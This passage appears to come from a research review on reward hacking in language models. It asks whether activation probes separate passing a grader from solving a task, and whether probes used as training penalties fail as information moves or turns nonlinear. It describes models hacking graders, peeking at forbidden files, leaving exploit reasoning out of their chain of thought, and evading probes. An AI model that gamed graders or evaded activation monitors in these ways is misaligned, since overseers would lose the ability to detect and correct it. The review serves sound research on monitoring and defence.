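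Another of their results, from before they applied any penalty, bears more directly on the distinction. They fitted an activation detector only on successful hacks, meaning those that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. On problems with editable tests, it detected successful hacks with an AUROC of 0.99. For all attempted hacks, the AUROC was 0.30, so the detector usually ranked an attempt below an honest answer to the same problem. Most of these attempts had failed the visible tests, and the detector had apparently learned to recognise answers that pass at least as much as answers that cheat. Very few problems contained successful hacks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the activations seem to carry information about both passing and cheating, and the labels affect which of these a probe picks up.

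### How the judgements develop during training

Beigi and colleagues studied the distinction more directly than anyone else, although their reward did not include a detector. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open programming model, on about 3,200 competition problems. The grader used an incomplete set of tests and had three weaknesses that a program could exploit. The researchers kept a complete set of tests out of training and used it to measure the true pass rate. The pass rate on the grader rose to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65 per cent of answers were hacks.

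A model's answers change during training, so a change in how it talks about them could just reflect the new answers. To avoid this, the researchers assembled a fixed set of programs that included correct solutions, partly correct ones, hacks and ordinary failures. At every checkpoint they asked the model the three questions described earlier, about correctness, the grader and any gap between the two. Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies from 0 to 5. After the researchers divided the scores into high and low, human annotators agreed with them in about 92 per cent of the cases they checked.

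The table shows the training step at which each judgement crossed the researchers' threshold, first in the activations and then in the replies. Sustained hacking, which they defined as a hack rate of at least 25 per cent at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164.

| Judgement | Layer where the signal appears | Step in activations | Step in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the program solves the task | 22 | 22 | 27 |
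| What the grader will accept | 28 | 43 | 47 |
| How a program could exploit the gap | 34 | 96 | 103 |

The three judgements partly overlap. Scores for predicting the grader and for explaining an exploit had a rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for assessing correctness and explaining an exploit. The model scored high on both assessing correctness and predicting the grader for 40 per cent of the programs, and on all three judgements for 23 per cent.

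The order in the table seems to conflict with the earlier sorting example, in which the model was already hacking at step 40 but only acknowledged it at step 140. This is partly because single hacks appear long before hacking becomes common. Another reason is that the correctness score measures how clearly the model assesses a program, so a clear but wrong assessment can score 4 or 5. At step 40, the model reasoned that its object ensured "equality with the target", and the researchers classed this as a belief that the solution was correct. An early rise in the correctness score therefore doesn't mean that the model could tell hacks from solutions.

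The sorting example is useful because the hack barely changed. R was high and R* low at steps 40, 80 and 140, so a developer who measured only these two scores would have missed the shift in the model's reasoning.

The same shift appears across the fixed set of hacks. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82 per cent of them as correct solutions and acknowledged that 11 per cent were wrong. At step 80, the figures were 53 and 34 per cent, with the model uncertain about the rest. By step 200, it treated 14 per cent as correct and acknowledged that 74 per cent were wrong. This is the best evidence that training on a hackable grader can strengthen the distinction instead of weakening it. But the percentages cover only hacks, so they would also shift if the model became more likely to call any program wrong. Knowing how often it wrongly rejected the honest solutions would help separate the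 two explanations.

The replies also helped to predict hacking. The researchers tracked the share of the fixed hacks on which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. Checkpoints that had a high share but hacked on less than 5 per cent of tasks averaged a hack rate of 37 per cent twenty steps later. Those with a low share that already hacked on 15 to 30 per cent of tasks averaged only 25 per cent after the same interval. The share also grew with model size, from 0.10 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.78 in the 14-billion-parameter model, while the hack rate rose from 8 to 65 per cent. The two didn't always rise together, as Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest share, 0.82, but a hack rate of 48 per cent.

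Even without a penalty on its reasoning, the main model's chain of thought omitted about a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked directly. The activation directions still scored high, between 0.74 and 0.88, in cases where the chain of thought lacked a judgement that the direct question produced. This supports the view that the activations can contain a judgement that the model leaves out of its reasoning. But these activations come from the direct questions, whereas a monitor in use would have to detect the hack while the model was writing it.

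### What remains when hacking stops

At step 180, when about 40 per cent of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards. They rewarded one copy based on the true outcome, which works much like a perfect detector with a full penalty because hacks get no reward. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, and the share of answers that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49 per cent. Yet the model could still explain the hacks almost as well as before. Its share of high scores on all three questions stayed at about 0.73 during the drop and ended at 0.71.

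After 80 steps of this training, the researchers switched the model back to the hackable grader. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This fits the view that training had stopped the model from hacking without removing what it had learned about the grader. A simpler explanation is that the model still wrote hacks about 3 per cent of the time, so it didn't have to discover them again. The fast return shows that something useful for hacking survived, which could be the judgement, the habit of writing particular hacks, or both.

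Other copies of the model provide some evidence that it had learned more than one trick. After the researchers fixed two of the grader's three weaknesses, 85 to 91 per cent of hacks came to use the remaining one. The model's explanations of that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before hacks using it became common. When the reward was random, the share of high scores fell over 70 steps from 0.74 to about 0.15, the level in an honest model. The ability evidently isn't permanent, but a reward that correctly punished every hack did little to remove it.

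The three directions also influence what the model does. Removing them reduced hacking with almost no loss of general coding accuracy, and adding them to the activations increased hacking. The small loss was not guaranteed, since removing a different direction, one associated with success at coding, lowered accuracy from 0.61 to 0.44. The researchers fitted the three directions while the model was assessing programs, but removing them changed how it wrote programs, so the two activities must share some internal machinery. Even so, Beigi and colleagues conclude only that the directions affect behaviour that depends on the grader.

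Hu and colleagues found similar evidence with a simpler test. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B six multiple-choice questions about the hacks in their coding experiment, 48 times each, before and after reinforcement learning. The model identified the mechanisms as reward hacks at both points, so they concluded that lost knowledge couldn't explain why the trained model disguised its hacks. However, recognising a hack in a direct question is easier than noticing one in the middle of a task, so the test shows that the knowledge was available but not that the model used it while coding.

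### A direction for taking shortcuts

*From Rebound to Remedy* studied this question using directions fitted on sentences unrelated to code, so the directions can't simply reflect what a hacked program looks like. The sentence pairs for its shortcut direction come close to the difference between passing and solving. In one pair, a support worker is measured by the number of tickets closed. In the first sentence, the worker closes tickets without fixing anything. In the second, the worker fixes the underlying problems because that is the purpose of the measure.

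The researchers trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions. In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with code that only printed a message. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking. This fits the earlier argument that hacking increases reward most when honest solutions rarely pass.

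The average score along the shortcut direction rose with the hack rate and stayed flat when the models couldn't rewrite the tests. The direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The directions for deception and for awareness of being tested tracked hacking much less closely. The researchers infer that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. That may be right, but a weak result from one deception direction doesn't rule out that the models represent deception elsewhere, particularly when the direction comes from sentences about other subjects.

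They also refitted all three directions after training, using the same sentences. Each refitted direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its counterpart in the original model, so training on a hackable grader had barely changed how the models represented these ideas in ordinary sentences. Together with the high AUROC, this suggests that a probe fitted before training can keep working as hacking spreads. But they refitted the directions only in models trained without any penalty on the shortcut score.

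### Pressure on the activations

None of the training runs that support this view tested whether the signal survives a penalty on the activations that carry it. The monitor in the ICML experiments and the detector that Qwen3-8B learned to evade both read text, and Beigi's team had no detector in the reward. Training therefore put little pressure on the activations to change, so it is not surprising that they remained readable. A probe may look more robust than a text monitor only because nobody has trained against it.

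*From Rebound to Remedy* later penalised the shortcut score by reducing the reward of answers that scored above their group's average. (The paper says the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but that would give every answer in a group the same score, so it presumably comes from the end of each answer.) The stronger version of the penalty cut the hack rate from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 15.1 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper doesn't report whether the shortcut direction still identified the remaining hacks, so it isn't clear whether they went undetected or the penalty was too weak to prevent them.

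Jiang and colleagues give a better answer to the objection. They also used their activation detector as a penalty in training, and report that the detector stayed accurate as the model changed. With a strong penalty, hacks fell from 82–91 per cent of passing answers to 1–5 per cent. Answers that passed honestly rose from 5–8 to 27–32 per cent of all attempts, although only about half of these also passed the hidden tests. With the weakest penalty, 81 per cent of passing answers were still hacks, as the payoff condition would predict. So training a model against a probe on its own activations can make it more honest, at least for a while.

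Wong and colleagues got a less reassuring result with Qwen3-4B, which they trained without a chain of thought. They penalised answers that a probe flagged, without passing gradients through the probe's score. On the same text, the probe's scores were on average 0.24 lower for the trained model than for the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model first learned hacks that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. When they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the activations didn't shift in this way, but the model still learned hacks that the probe missed.

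The difference between these two results may come partly from the probes. Wong's main probe was trained on data from outside the training environment, while Jiang's was trained on many thousands of labelled answers to the same kind of problem. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe on hacks from three earlier runs of their own environment, it suppressed hacking in new runs too. But the activations still shifted, and the probe's scores fell by 0.32 in runs that used a different order of training data, so a probe can work as a penalty while becoming less accurate.

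Wong's team also trained on far more answers than Jiang's. Jiang's team sampled eight answers per step for 120 steps, or 960 in all, and even their longest runs, at 360 steps, used fewer than 3,000. Wong's team sampled 256 answers per step for 400 steps, which is more than 100,000. A probe that still works after training on a few thousand answers might fail after a hundred thousand, and large developers train for longer still. An attached score would apply more direct pressure, and Fel and colleagues have shown that it can reduce the original probe's performance to near chance.

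Even so, the model may still distinguish passing from solving after the original probe's score falls. The fall shows that the same text now produces activations that this probe rates as less hack-like, but a probe refitted on the trained model might still separate the hacks from the honest answers.

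## The view that the distinction moves to where the old detector does not read

Fel and colleagues provide the best evidence that information can survive training in a form the original probe no longer detects. They trained several kinds of model with penalties based on scores computed from activations, tested the original probe on the trained models, and then fitted new probes. In most cases, a new linear probe worked about as well as the original had before training. If reward-hacking models behave the same way, a developer whose probe has stopped working mainly needs a new probe.

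They prefer "circumvention" to "obfuscation" because, as a footnote puts it, they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation", the procedure that calculates the gradients. If a piece of information helps with the task and a penalty blocks one way of using it, the gradient strengthens other ways that still reduce the error. If the information moves only because of the gradient, one can try to predict where it will go, and part of their paper does this mathematically.

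The paper is a preprint from Goodfire, a company with a stake in the answer. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation that sells help with training models, and its *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* presents interpretability as the key to alignment. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation and announced a research programme on shaping what models learn during training. Goodfire's *intentional design* expresses the hope that this research will make it possible to align the training process itself. The programme would be much less attractive if training on internal signals always ruined them.

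No independent replication of the paper seems to have appeared. Goodfire's general approach had already drawn criticism, including a LessWrong post that, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, argues that optimisation degrades interpretability tools and that harmful behaviour could develop through channels nobody monitors. The paper's experiments bear directly on that concern, and some results are awkward for Goodfire, especially the failure of its own original probe.

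### The forbidden file

The number-puzzle experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and the game Countdown. The model read some numbers from a file and submitted arithmetic expressions to reach a target. It could find the target honestly, as the lowest value of an interval in the prompt, or open the forbidden file that contained it. The reward was 0 for failure and, for a correct expression, 1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and at least 0.8 after that, so the model lost little by needing several tries.

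Training lasted 150 updates, each with 512 attempts in groups of 32. Ordinary training raised the peek rate, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file, from about 0.15 to 1.00 in ten updates. The peek rate rose in the same way when Fel and colleagues penalised activations along a random direction, so the other penalties didn't work simply because adding another number to the reward disturbed training.

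They obtained their real directions in two ways: by fitting a linear probe on the original model's activations as it called for permitted or forbidden files, and by taking the difference of means between hacked and honest solutions to software tasks unrelated to number puzzles. They scored each attempt by its highest value along the direction at any token of layer 19. They then subtracted 0.4 from the reward for each standard deviation the score was above its group's average, or added 0.4 for each standard deviation below it.

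Because each attempt is scored relative to its group, the penalty is harshest when cheating is rare. If the score separates peeking from honest attempts perfectly and 5 of 32 attempts peek, which is close to the initial rate, a peeking attempt scores 2.32 standard deviations above average and an honest one 0.43 below. After the adjustment, successful peeking earns 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, an honest failure earns 0.17 and an honest first-try success earns 1.17, so peeking is the worst choice. If half the group peeks, the rewards are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, so peeking again beats an honest failure. The penalty had a good chance of working here partly because it started before peeking had spread.

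Fel and colleagues computed the score from the model in training, with the score either detached or attached, or from a frozen reference model given the same text. All variants suppressed peeking within about ten updates. Honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98, averaged over three runs of each variant.

Deleting the cheating attempts worked much less well. The filtering baseline removed every attempt that opened the file before calculating advantages, and it prevented peeking in only one of three runs. A deleted attempt gets no negative advantage, so the model can only learn not to peek from the honest attempts that remain. That may be why filtering was unreliable, though Fel and colleagues don't test this. The result is still surprising, because the filter removed exactly the attempts that had cheated, while the internal scores only estimated which ones had.

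The original probe did not come through equally well in every variant.

| How the score entered training | Original probe, balanced accuracy | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| Attached score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Other variants | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Attaching the score adds the gradient term that changes the activations for a fixed text, and the original probe's accuracy dropped furthest where this term was present. Behaviour in the two cases was almost the same, so a developer could not have told from the peek rate alone that one of the probes had failed. The attached run ended with a broken probe and an honest model, so a broken probe is not in itself a sign of hidden hacking. Both probes also read transcripts from the original model, which limits what can be concluded from the refitted scores.

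### What carried over to chess

Penalties that taught the model only to avoid one file in one game would be of little use elsewhere, so Fel and colleagues tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles, with the solution in another forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Model | Opened the solution file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| After ordinary training on Countdown | 0.99 | 0.01 |
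| After an internal penalty, model's own activations | at most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
| After an internal penalty, frozen model's activations | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

Cheating transferred as readily as honesty did. Honest solving also improved more than the end of peeking alone would explain. The original model solved 26 per cent of puzzles honestly and peeked in 30 per cent of episodes, so it solved about 37 per cent of the puzzles where it didn't peek. At that rate a model that never peeked would solve 37 per cent, but the penalised models solved 48 to 71 per cent. Training on number puzzles presumably made them better at working through a task with tools.

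However, the two environments are similar. Each has a file that the prompt forbids, and a model can behave well in both by learning to leave forbidden files alone. Code that passes a weak test without solving the problem involves no such file and usually no explicit prohibition, so the chess result doesn't show that a penalty would carry over to such hacks.

### Harmful answers as a second test

The second test concerns harmful answers. It matters here because the training pressure was stronger and the researchers ran it long enough to see the original probe fail completely. They took the setting from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), in which Libon and colleagues train a model through an attached probe score and refit the probe after every update. Libon also commented on Goodfire's draft, so the two groups are not entirely independent.

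Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. They used no task reward, so only the internal score pushed the models to change, while a separate term kept each model close to its original behaviour. To test the probes, they ran 1,000 stored answers from a public dataset through each trained model.

The original probe's AUROC started at 0.87. With an attached score, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or was refitted during training. A new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe supplied a detached reward instead, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. With no penalty for harm, it stayed at 0.87, so ordinary drift during these short runs can't explain the drop.

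In a further comparison to isolate the cause, the researchers began with a penalty whose gradient could reach the model only through the probabilities of the text it wrote, then added an attached penalty on its activations. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one run, but the effect has the same direction in both models and agrees with the result from the number puzzle.

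After 400 updates with an attached score, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30. Reversing its ranking would give 0.70, but refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Moving the monitor to another layer without refitting would not have solved this, because probes fitted on the original model had lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. The penalty acted on layer 19, but its gradient passes back through all the earlier layers.

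Libon and colleagues show how such a failure begins. During the first five training steps against a frozen probe, the activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted in the same direction, toward the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The two groups stayed separable, but the harmful ones crossed the boundary, so the probe stopped flagging them. A new threshold is enough to repair the monitor if every score drops by the same amount, but it can't fix an AUROC of 0.30, which means the ranking is reversed.

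The two groups also mean different things by keeping a model monitorable. For Libon and colleagues, probes retrained on the current model still detect harmfulness. Fel's team also asks whether the probe from before training still works, and under Libon's method it mostly doesn't. Both claims can be true, and which one matters depends on whether a developer will have labelled examples to refit the probe after training.

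A frozen scoring model avoided most of the damage to the probe and changed behaviour more than the attached probe did. Among checkpoints that stayed useful, the average harm score on a standard set of harmful requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the attached probe. Refusals of harmless requests were also more common, at 14 to 20 per cent compared with 2 to 10 per cent for the attached probe.

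Longer training against the frozen score caused a different failure. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86, and measured harm was still near 0.01. But the models now answered harmful requests with long moralising speeches or strings of refusal phrases, and Mistral answered only 40 per cent of harmless requests and Llama 58 per cent. The gradient could not change the frozen model's activations, so the only way to improve the score was to change the text. In a reward-hacking run, the equivalent would be a hack that the frozen model scores as honest work. Wong and colleagues have already seen models learn hacks that a probe misses, so keeping the probe accurate on old text would do little to rule this out.

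### Why a direction can turn without breaking the probe

The measurements don't fit very well with the idea that a probe fails because the direction for harmfulness has turned away from it. Fel and colleagues recomputed the difference of means during training and found that it had turned under every method. Attached scores turned it by up to 62 degrees on Mistral, but the frozen scoring model also turned it by about 50 degrees, and in that run the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84.

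The number puzzle gives a similar result. After attached training, a refitted probe had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original (an angle of 58 degrees), compared with 0.65 to 0.75 (41 to 49 degrees) for the other variants. A difference of about 10 to 15 degrees separated a probe with near-chance accuracy from probes with almost 90% accuracy.

A difference of means describes how the activations change when the concept is present. Fel and colleagues call this a pattern, following a distinction from brain imaging. A probe is a filter, the combination of coordinates from which the concept is easiest to detect. In their simplest model, if v is the pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (how much each coordinate varies, and which coordinates vary together), the best linear filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. The pattern and the filter point in the same direction if the activations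 vary equally in all directions, and usually differ otherwise.

An old probe keeps working as long as the new pattern still changes its score enough relative to the noise in that score. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two coordinates, and hacks originally raise that coordinate by 2 and leave the second unchanged. After training, hacks raise the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 2.4, so the pattern has turned by about 50 degrees. The probe still scores hacks 2 higher than honest answers, and if the noise in the first coordinate is unchanged, its AUROC stays the same.

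A smaller turn can make the old probe useless. Take the earlier probe that subtracts a second coordinate from the first to cancel their shared noise. Before training, hacks again raise only the first coordinate, by 2. If training makes them raise both by 2, the pattern turns by only 45 degrees, but the hack now changes the probe's output by 2 − 2 = 0, so the probe does no better than chance. A new probe could use either coordinate but could no longer cancel the noise, so it might do somewhat worse than the original did before training.

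Activations also change in ways other than rotation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes that decayed to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Rotating the activations back undid about half of the drift. Undoing the rest required a correction that also stretched or skewed the space, along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. This suggests that probes can go out of date even when nobody penalises what they read, and that a developer can't tell from a single angle how far out of date they are.

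### How training rebuilds information elsewhere

The experiments show that new probes succeed where old ones fail. To explain why a model would rebuild information after losing access to it, Fel and colleagues study a network small enough to solve by hand. The network is supervised and predicts a number, so it involves no reward or sampling of answers.

The input x has some features the developers want the network to use and one that they don't. An encoder W turns the input into hidden activations z = Wx, and a head w turns those into a prediction. Once the network has learned to use the unwanted feature, the developers remove the hidden direction that carries it with a projection P, which sets the component along that direction to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The head now receives h = Pz, and training continues with P fixed. A very strong penalty would approach this kind of removal.

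If δ is the prediction minus the correct value, and E means an average over the data, the paper's Proposition 1 gives the changes that training now makes (for squared error, ignoring the step size):

change in w = −PW E[δx]

change in W = −(Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

The second line explains the rebuilding. All the encoder's new activity lies along Pw, the part of the head that survived the projection. The removed direction gets no update, so the old encoding stays unchanged in z, where it can't affect the head's output. The size of the update for the unwanted feature depends on how strongly that feature correlates with the error. This correlation is largest just after the removal, because the prediction has lost everything the feature contributed.

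Here is an example with two hidden coordinates. Let g be the feature the developers want and u the one they don't. They are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct value is g + u. The first hidden coordinate holds g, the second holds u, and the head adds them, so the prediction is perfect. If the second coordinate is removed, the prediction becomes g and the error is −u. The error has no correlation with g and a correlation of −1 with u, while Pw is (1, 0). By the formula, the encoder therefore starts writing u into the first coordinate. With a step size of 0.1, training goes as follows.

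| Training step | First hidden coordinate | Head's weight on it | Amount of u in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after removal | g | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | g + 0.10u | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | g + 0.19u | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.99g + 0.41u | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| At the end | about 0.85g + 0.85u | about 1.18 | 1.00 |

By the end, the prediction is g + u again, just as it would be without the intervention. The second coordinate still holds u and the projection still blocks it, but the prediction now gets u through the remaining coordinate. The word "circumvention" is meant to describe this kind of result, where nothing in the calculation refers to a probe or to avoiding one.

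The table shows that the rebuilding starts at the first step. It doesn't require any u in the first coordinate beforehand, because the update doesn't depend on how much is already there. The new encoding shares its coordinate with g, so if the developers notice the problem and remove the first coordinate as well, they also destroy g, the feature they wanted to keep. In a larger version of this network, a second removal soon after the first lowered accuracy below what a model could achieve without the unwanted feature. With longer training, the two features slowly separated again.

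In theory, deep networks behave in much the same way. In a residual network, where each block adds its output to a shared stream of activations, every block before the intervention receives the signal to rebuild. This may be related to Mistral's probes losing accuracy from layer 6 when the penalty was at layer 19.

An experiment on bird photographs closely matches the theory. Fel and colleagues trained the image network DINOv2 on 2,066 pictures in which every land bird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They penalised reliance on the background along one fixed direction. Accuracy on birds in unusual places improved, but the direction that encoded the background moved away from the penalised one. When they recomputed the penalised direction every 50 steps, accuracy on the hardest group rose from about 85 to 95 per cent. When they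 recomputed it only every 5,000 steps, the network came to rely on the background again between updates.

They also trained a language model, OLMo-3-7B, on pairs of better and worse answers while penalising it for relying on a sycophancy direction. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed perfect. This is a mild case of the same movement, and a developer who kept using the original direction would have lost very little detection performance.

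The number puzzle and the harmful answers fit the theory less well than the paper implies. Under Proposition 1, information returns because the task still rewards its use. In the number puzzle, the penalised models had stopped peeking at the forbidden file and earned nearly full reward honestly, so rebuilding a signal about that file would have added little reward. A simpler account is that the attached gradient pushed the activations away from what the old probe detected, while a new probe could still tell the transcripts apart because the text shows which file the model opened. The old probe fails and the new one works under either account, but only rebuilding under task pressure would show that a model still uses the distinction.

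Refitting has a related weakness. When the original probe's accuracy falls, that is solid evidence that the activations changed, because the probe and the transcripts stayed the same. A new probe's success is harder to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a probe is refitted for each checkpoint, both the activations and the probe may have changed, and the new score could reflect either change or both. In one of its comparisons, two probes each scored 1.000 on validation data from situations where the model dealt with an ally, but when both were tested on the same set of trials with a rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

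A refitted probe may be detecting a different property that happens to match the labels. Libon and colleagues give an example in which a freshly fitted probe, applied to an answer that was harmless on average, gave its highest score to the word "bomb". That score might reflect a trace of harmfulness or just the topic. In reward hacking, a new probe might similarly detect a file name or a familiar piece of test-editing code rather than a judgement that the task is unsolved.

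### When no linear probe can find it

Refitting a linear probe does not help if training moves the information into a form where no linear boundary separates the classes. Fel and colleagues found this form in the bird network when they used LEACE, a harsher method than a penalty. LEACE erases a concept by giving every class the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible, so a linear probe can no longer tell the classes apart.

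They applied LEACE at the ninth block of DINOv2 while the whole network continued to train. At that block, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 for detecting the background, and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59. A small nonlinear network scored above 0.98 on the same activations. Within two more layers, both linear detectors worked again.

The information was in the covariances. The clouds of activations for land and water backgrounds had the same centre but different tilts, like two ellipses crossing at the middle. The earlier example of coordinates with matching or opposite signs has this property, and it can also show how the next layer turns the signal back into a linear one. Let the activations be a and b. For hacks they are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and for honest answers (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Consider

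m = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|)

For either kind of hack, |a + b| is 2 and |a − b| is 0, so m is 1. For either kind of honest answer, the two values swap, so m is −1. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and a layer can compute m as a weighted sum of four such units. An ordinary linear probe on m then separates the classes perfectly.

Most networks can therefore use a code of this sort, provided they have a nonlinear layer after it. Fel and colleagues show that the code is present even in untrained ReLU layers, as a by-product of units that mix two features. In their small residual network, a nonlinear probe could read the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect prediction) immediately after the first erasure. Training strengthens the code and enables a later layer to read it. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear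 layer above the erasure, the network couldn't use the code and its accuracy fell to chance.

If a linear encoding keeps coming back, the obvious remedy is to find and erase it each time. Unfortunately, this encourages the distinction to move to where the old detector does not read. The researchers tried repeated erasure on the small network at various intervals, with one run for each interval.

| Time between erasures | Linear probe, R² | Accuracy after a fresh erasure |
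|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. With slow erasures, the feature returned in linear form, where a linear probe could detect it, and each new erasure also removed some of the wanted information. With fast erasures, the linear probe detected almost nothing, yet the network performed as if it had full use of the feature, and a nonlinear probe recovered the feature with an R² of 0.99. Anyone who relied on the linear probe would have concluded that the erasure had worked. Measuring accuracy exposed the problem, because it was too high for a network that had lost the feature.

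The dividing line isn't fixed at 10 or 20 steps. In a second version of the experiment with five runs, erasing every 20 steps also ended in a nonlinear code. The feature kept returning in linear form for the first few hundred steps, but between steps 600 and 800 every run became immune to a fresh erasure. The linear route grows quickly because the head already reads the direction it uses. The nonlinear route starts slowly enough that a short experiment could easily miss it, because at first no later layer can read the code and strengthening it helps very little.

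The language-model results show no sign of this. The harmfulness runs included training against a probe refitted after every update, the kind of schedule that produced the nonlinear code in the small network. Even so, a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, and the advantage was about the same in a model trained without a penalty for harm. However, a penalty is gentler than erasure, and these runs lasted hundreds of updates, compared with thousands for the small network, so a longer run might give a different result.

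Fel and colleagues don't claim that a nonlinear probe would catch every case either. The code they found depends on products of two features, but a network could in principle combine more than two, or spread the information over several layers or tokens. They also report cases in the bird network where both their nonlinear probe and the linear ones failed, so the information may have been gone.

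## The view that the distinction can be lost or explained away

Refitting a probe helps only if the model's activations still distinguish its hacks from real solutions, and this could fail in three ways. Training could erase the difference between passing the grader and completing the task from the activations. The model could keep the difference in general but classify its own hacks as legitimate, which is usually called rationalisation. Or hacking could become a habit that involves no comparison between the grader and the task. The evidence for erasure is fairly good, but it comes from an image classifier. Rationalisation does occur in language models trained to hack, though the clearest case is one small model under one prompt. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether hacking becomes a habit.

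### How a penalty can erase a feature

In the bird experiments, Fel and colleagues compared several ways of penalising the image network for relying on the background. When they applied the penalties at the network's last layer and let the whole network train, accuracy on the hardest group of birds rose from 51.6 per cent to between 93 and 97.7 per cent. Under three of the penalties, the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly after training. Under the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, that probe performed close to chance, and a refitted nonlinear probe also failed to detect the background.

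The difference comes from whether the penalty includes the activation itself. Let e be how strongly the network encodes the background in its activations, and g how strongly the final prediction responds to those activations. In the simplest case, the Gradient penalty is g², so the network can lower it only by making the prediction respond less. Another penalty, Gradient × Input, multiplies the response by the activation and comes to g²e². The network can eliminate this penalty by setting either g or e to zero, and if it sets e to zero, it no longer encodes the background.

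If training lowers g²e² in very small steps and there is no task to learn, which of the two happens depends on whether e or g starts larger, because g² and e² fall by equal amounts until the smaller reaches 0. Starting from e = 2 and g = 1, training ends with e at about 1.73 and g at 0. The prediction no longer depends on the background, but a probe can still read the background from that layer. Starting from e = 1 and g = 2, training ends with e at 0, and no probe of that layer can detect the background.

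Fel and colleagues switched between these outcomes by scaling the part of the gradient that passes through the activation. The original probe kept working when the multiplier was small and suddenly failed above a critical value. In the second example above, the critical multiplier is e²/g², or a quarter. In the real network, the critical value was lower when the penalty was stronger, and a calculation without a task can't reproduce this. They tested only the original probe here, so the experiment shows when that probe fails but not whether the background has gone.

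Better evidence of erasure comes from the average activations for each combination of bird and background. Within each kind of bird, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged under Gradient × Input but stayed apart under Gradient. The averages merged when the researchers kept recomputing the penalised direction, normally every 100 steps, which stopped the network from re-encoding the background elsewhere.

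Fel's team say only that the nonlinear probe's failure suggests erasure, which seems about right. The probe was more powerful than the part of the network that turns the last layer into a prediction, so the network probably couldn't use anything the probe missed. But when the team applied the same penalties at an earlier layer, the original probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 under all of them. The photograph still shows the background, so the earliest layers must contain some information about it.

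Once a model has written a lookup table, that code is part of its input, so a powerful enough probe could always recover what the program does from the earliest layers. Training can't remove that information, but it could stop the model from computing the difference between passing the grader and completing the task in the layers where that computation would affect what the model does next.

### Whether a hacking model could afford to lose the distinction

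A model that hacks selectively would lose reward by dropping the distinction, unlike the bird network, which could ignore the background because the bird predicted the label just as well. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, hacking only the hard ones earned 0.10 more than always hacking, so dropping the distinction would help only if it lowered the penalty on the model's activations by more than 0.10. The model would then hack the easy tasks too, since always hacking still earns more than always being honest. Developers could check for this by looking for hacks on tasks the model used to solve.

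This protection depends on the share of tasks that are easy. Choosing correctly on an easy task is worth 0.2, so the average gain from selective hacking is 0.2 times that share. If only 5 per cent of tasks are easy, the average gain is 0.01, and a fairly weak pressure on the activations could outweigh it.

A model can also hack selectively without fully representing the distinction between passing the grader and completing the task. It could learn to write a lookup whenever a problem statement is long or mentions an unfamiliar algorithm, without representing that the lookup leaves the task unsolved. Its hacks would be concentrated on hard tasks, as they would be if it had compared what the grader checks with what the task requires.

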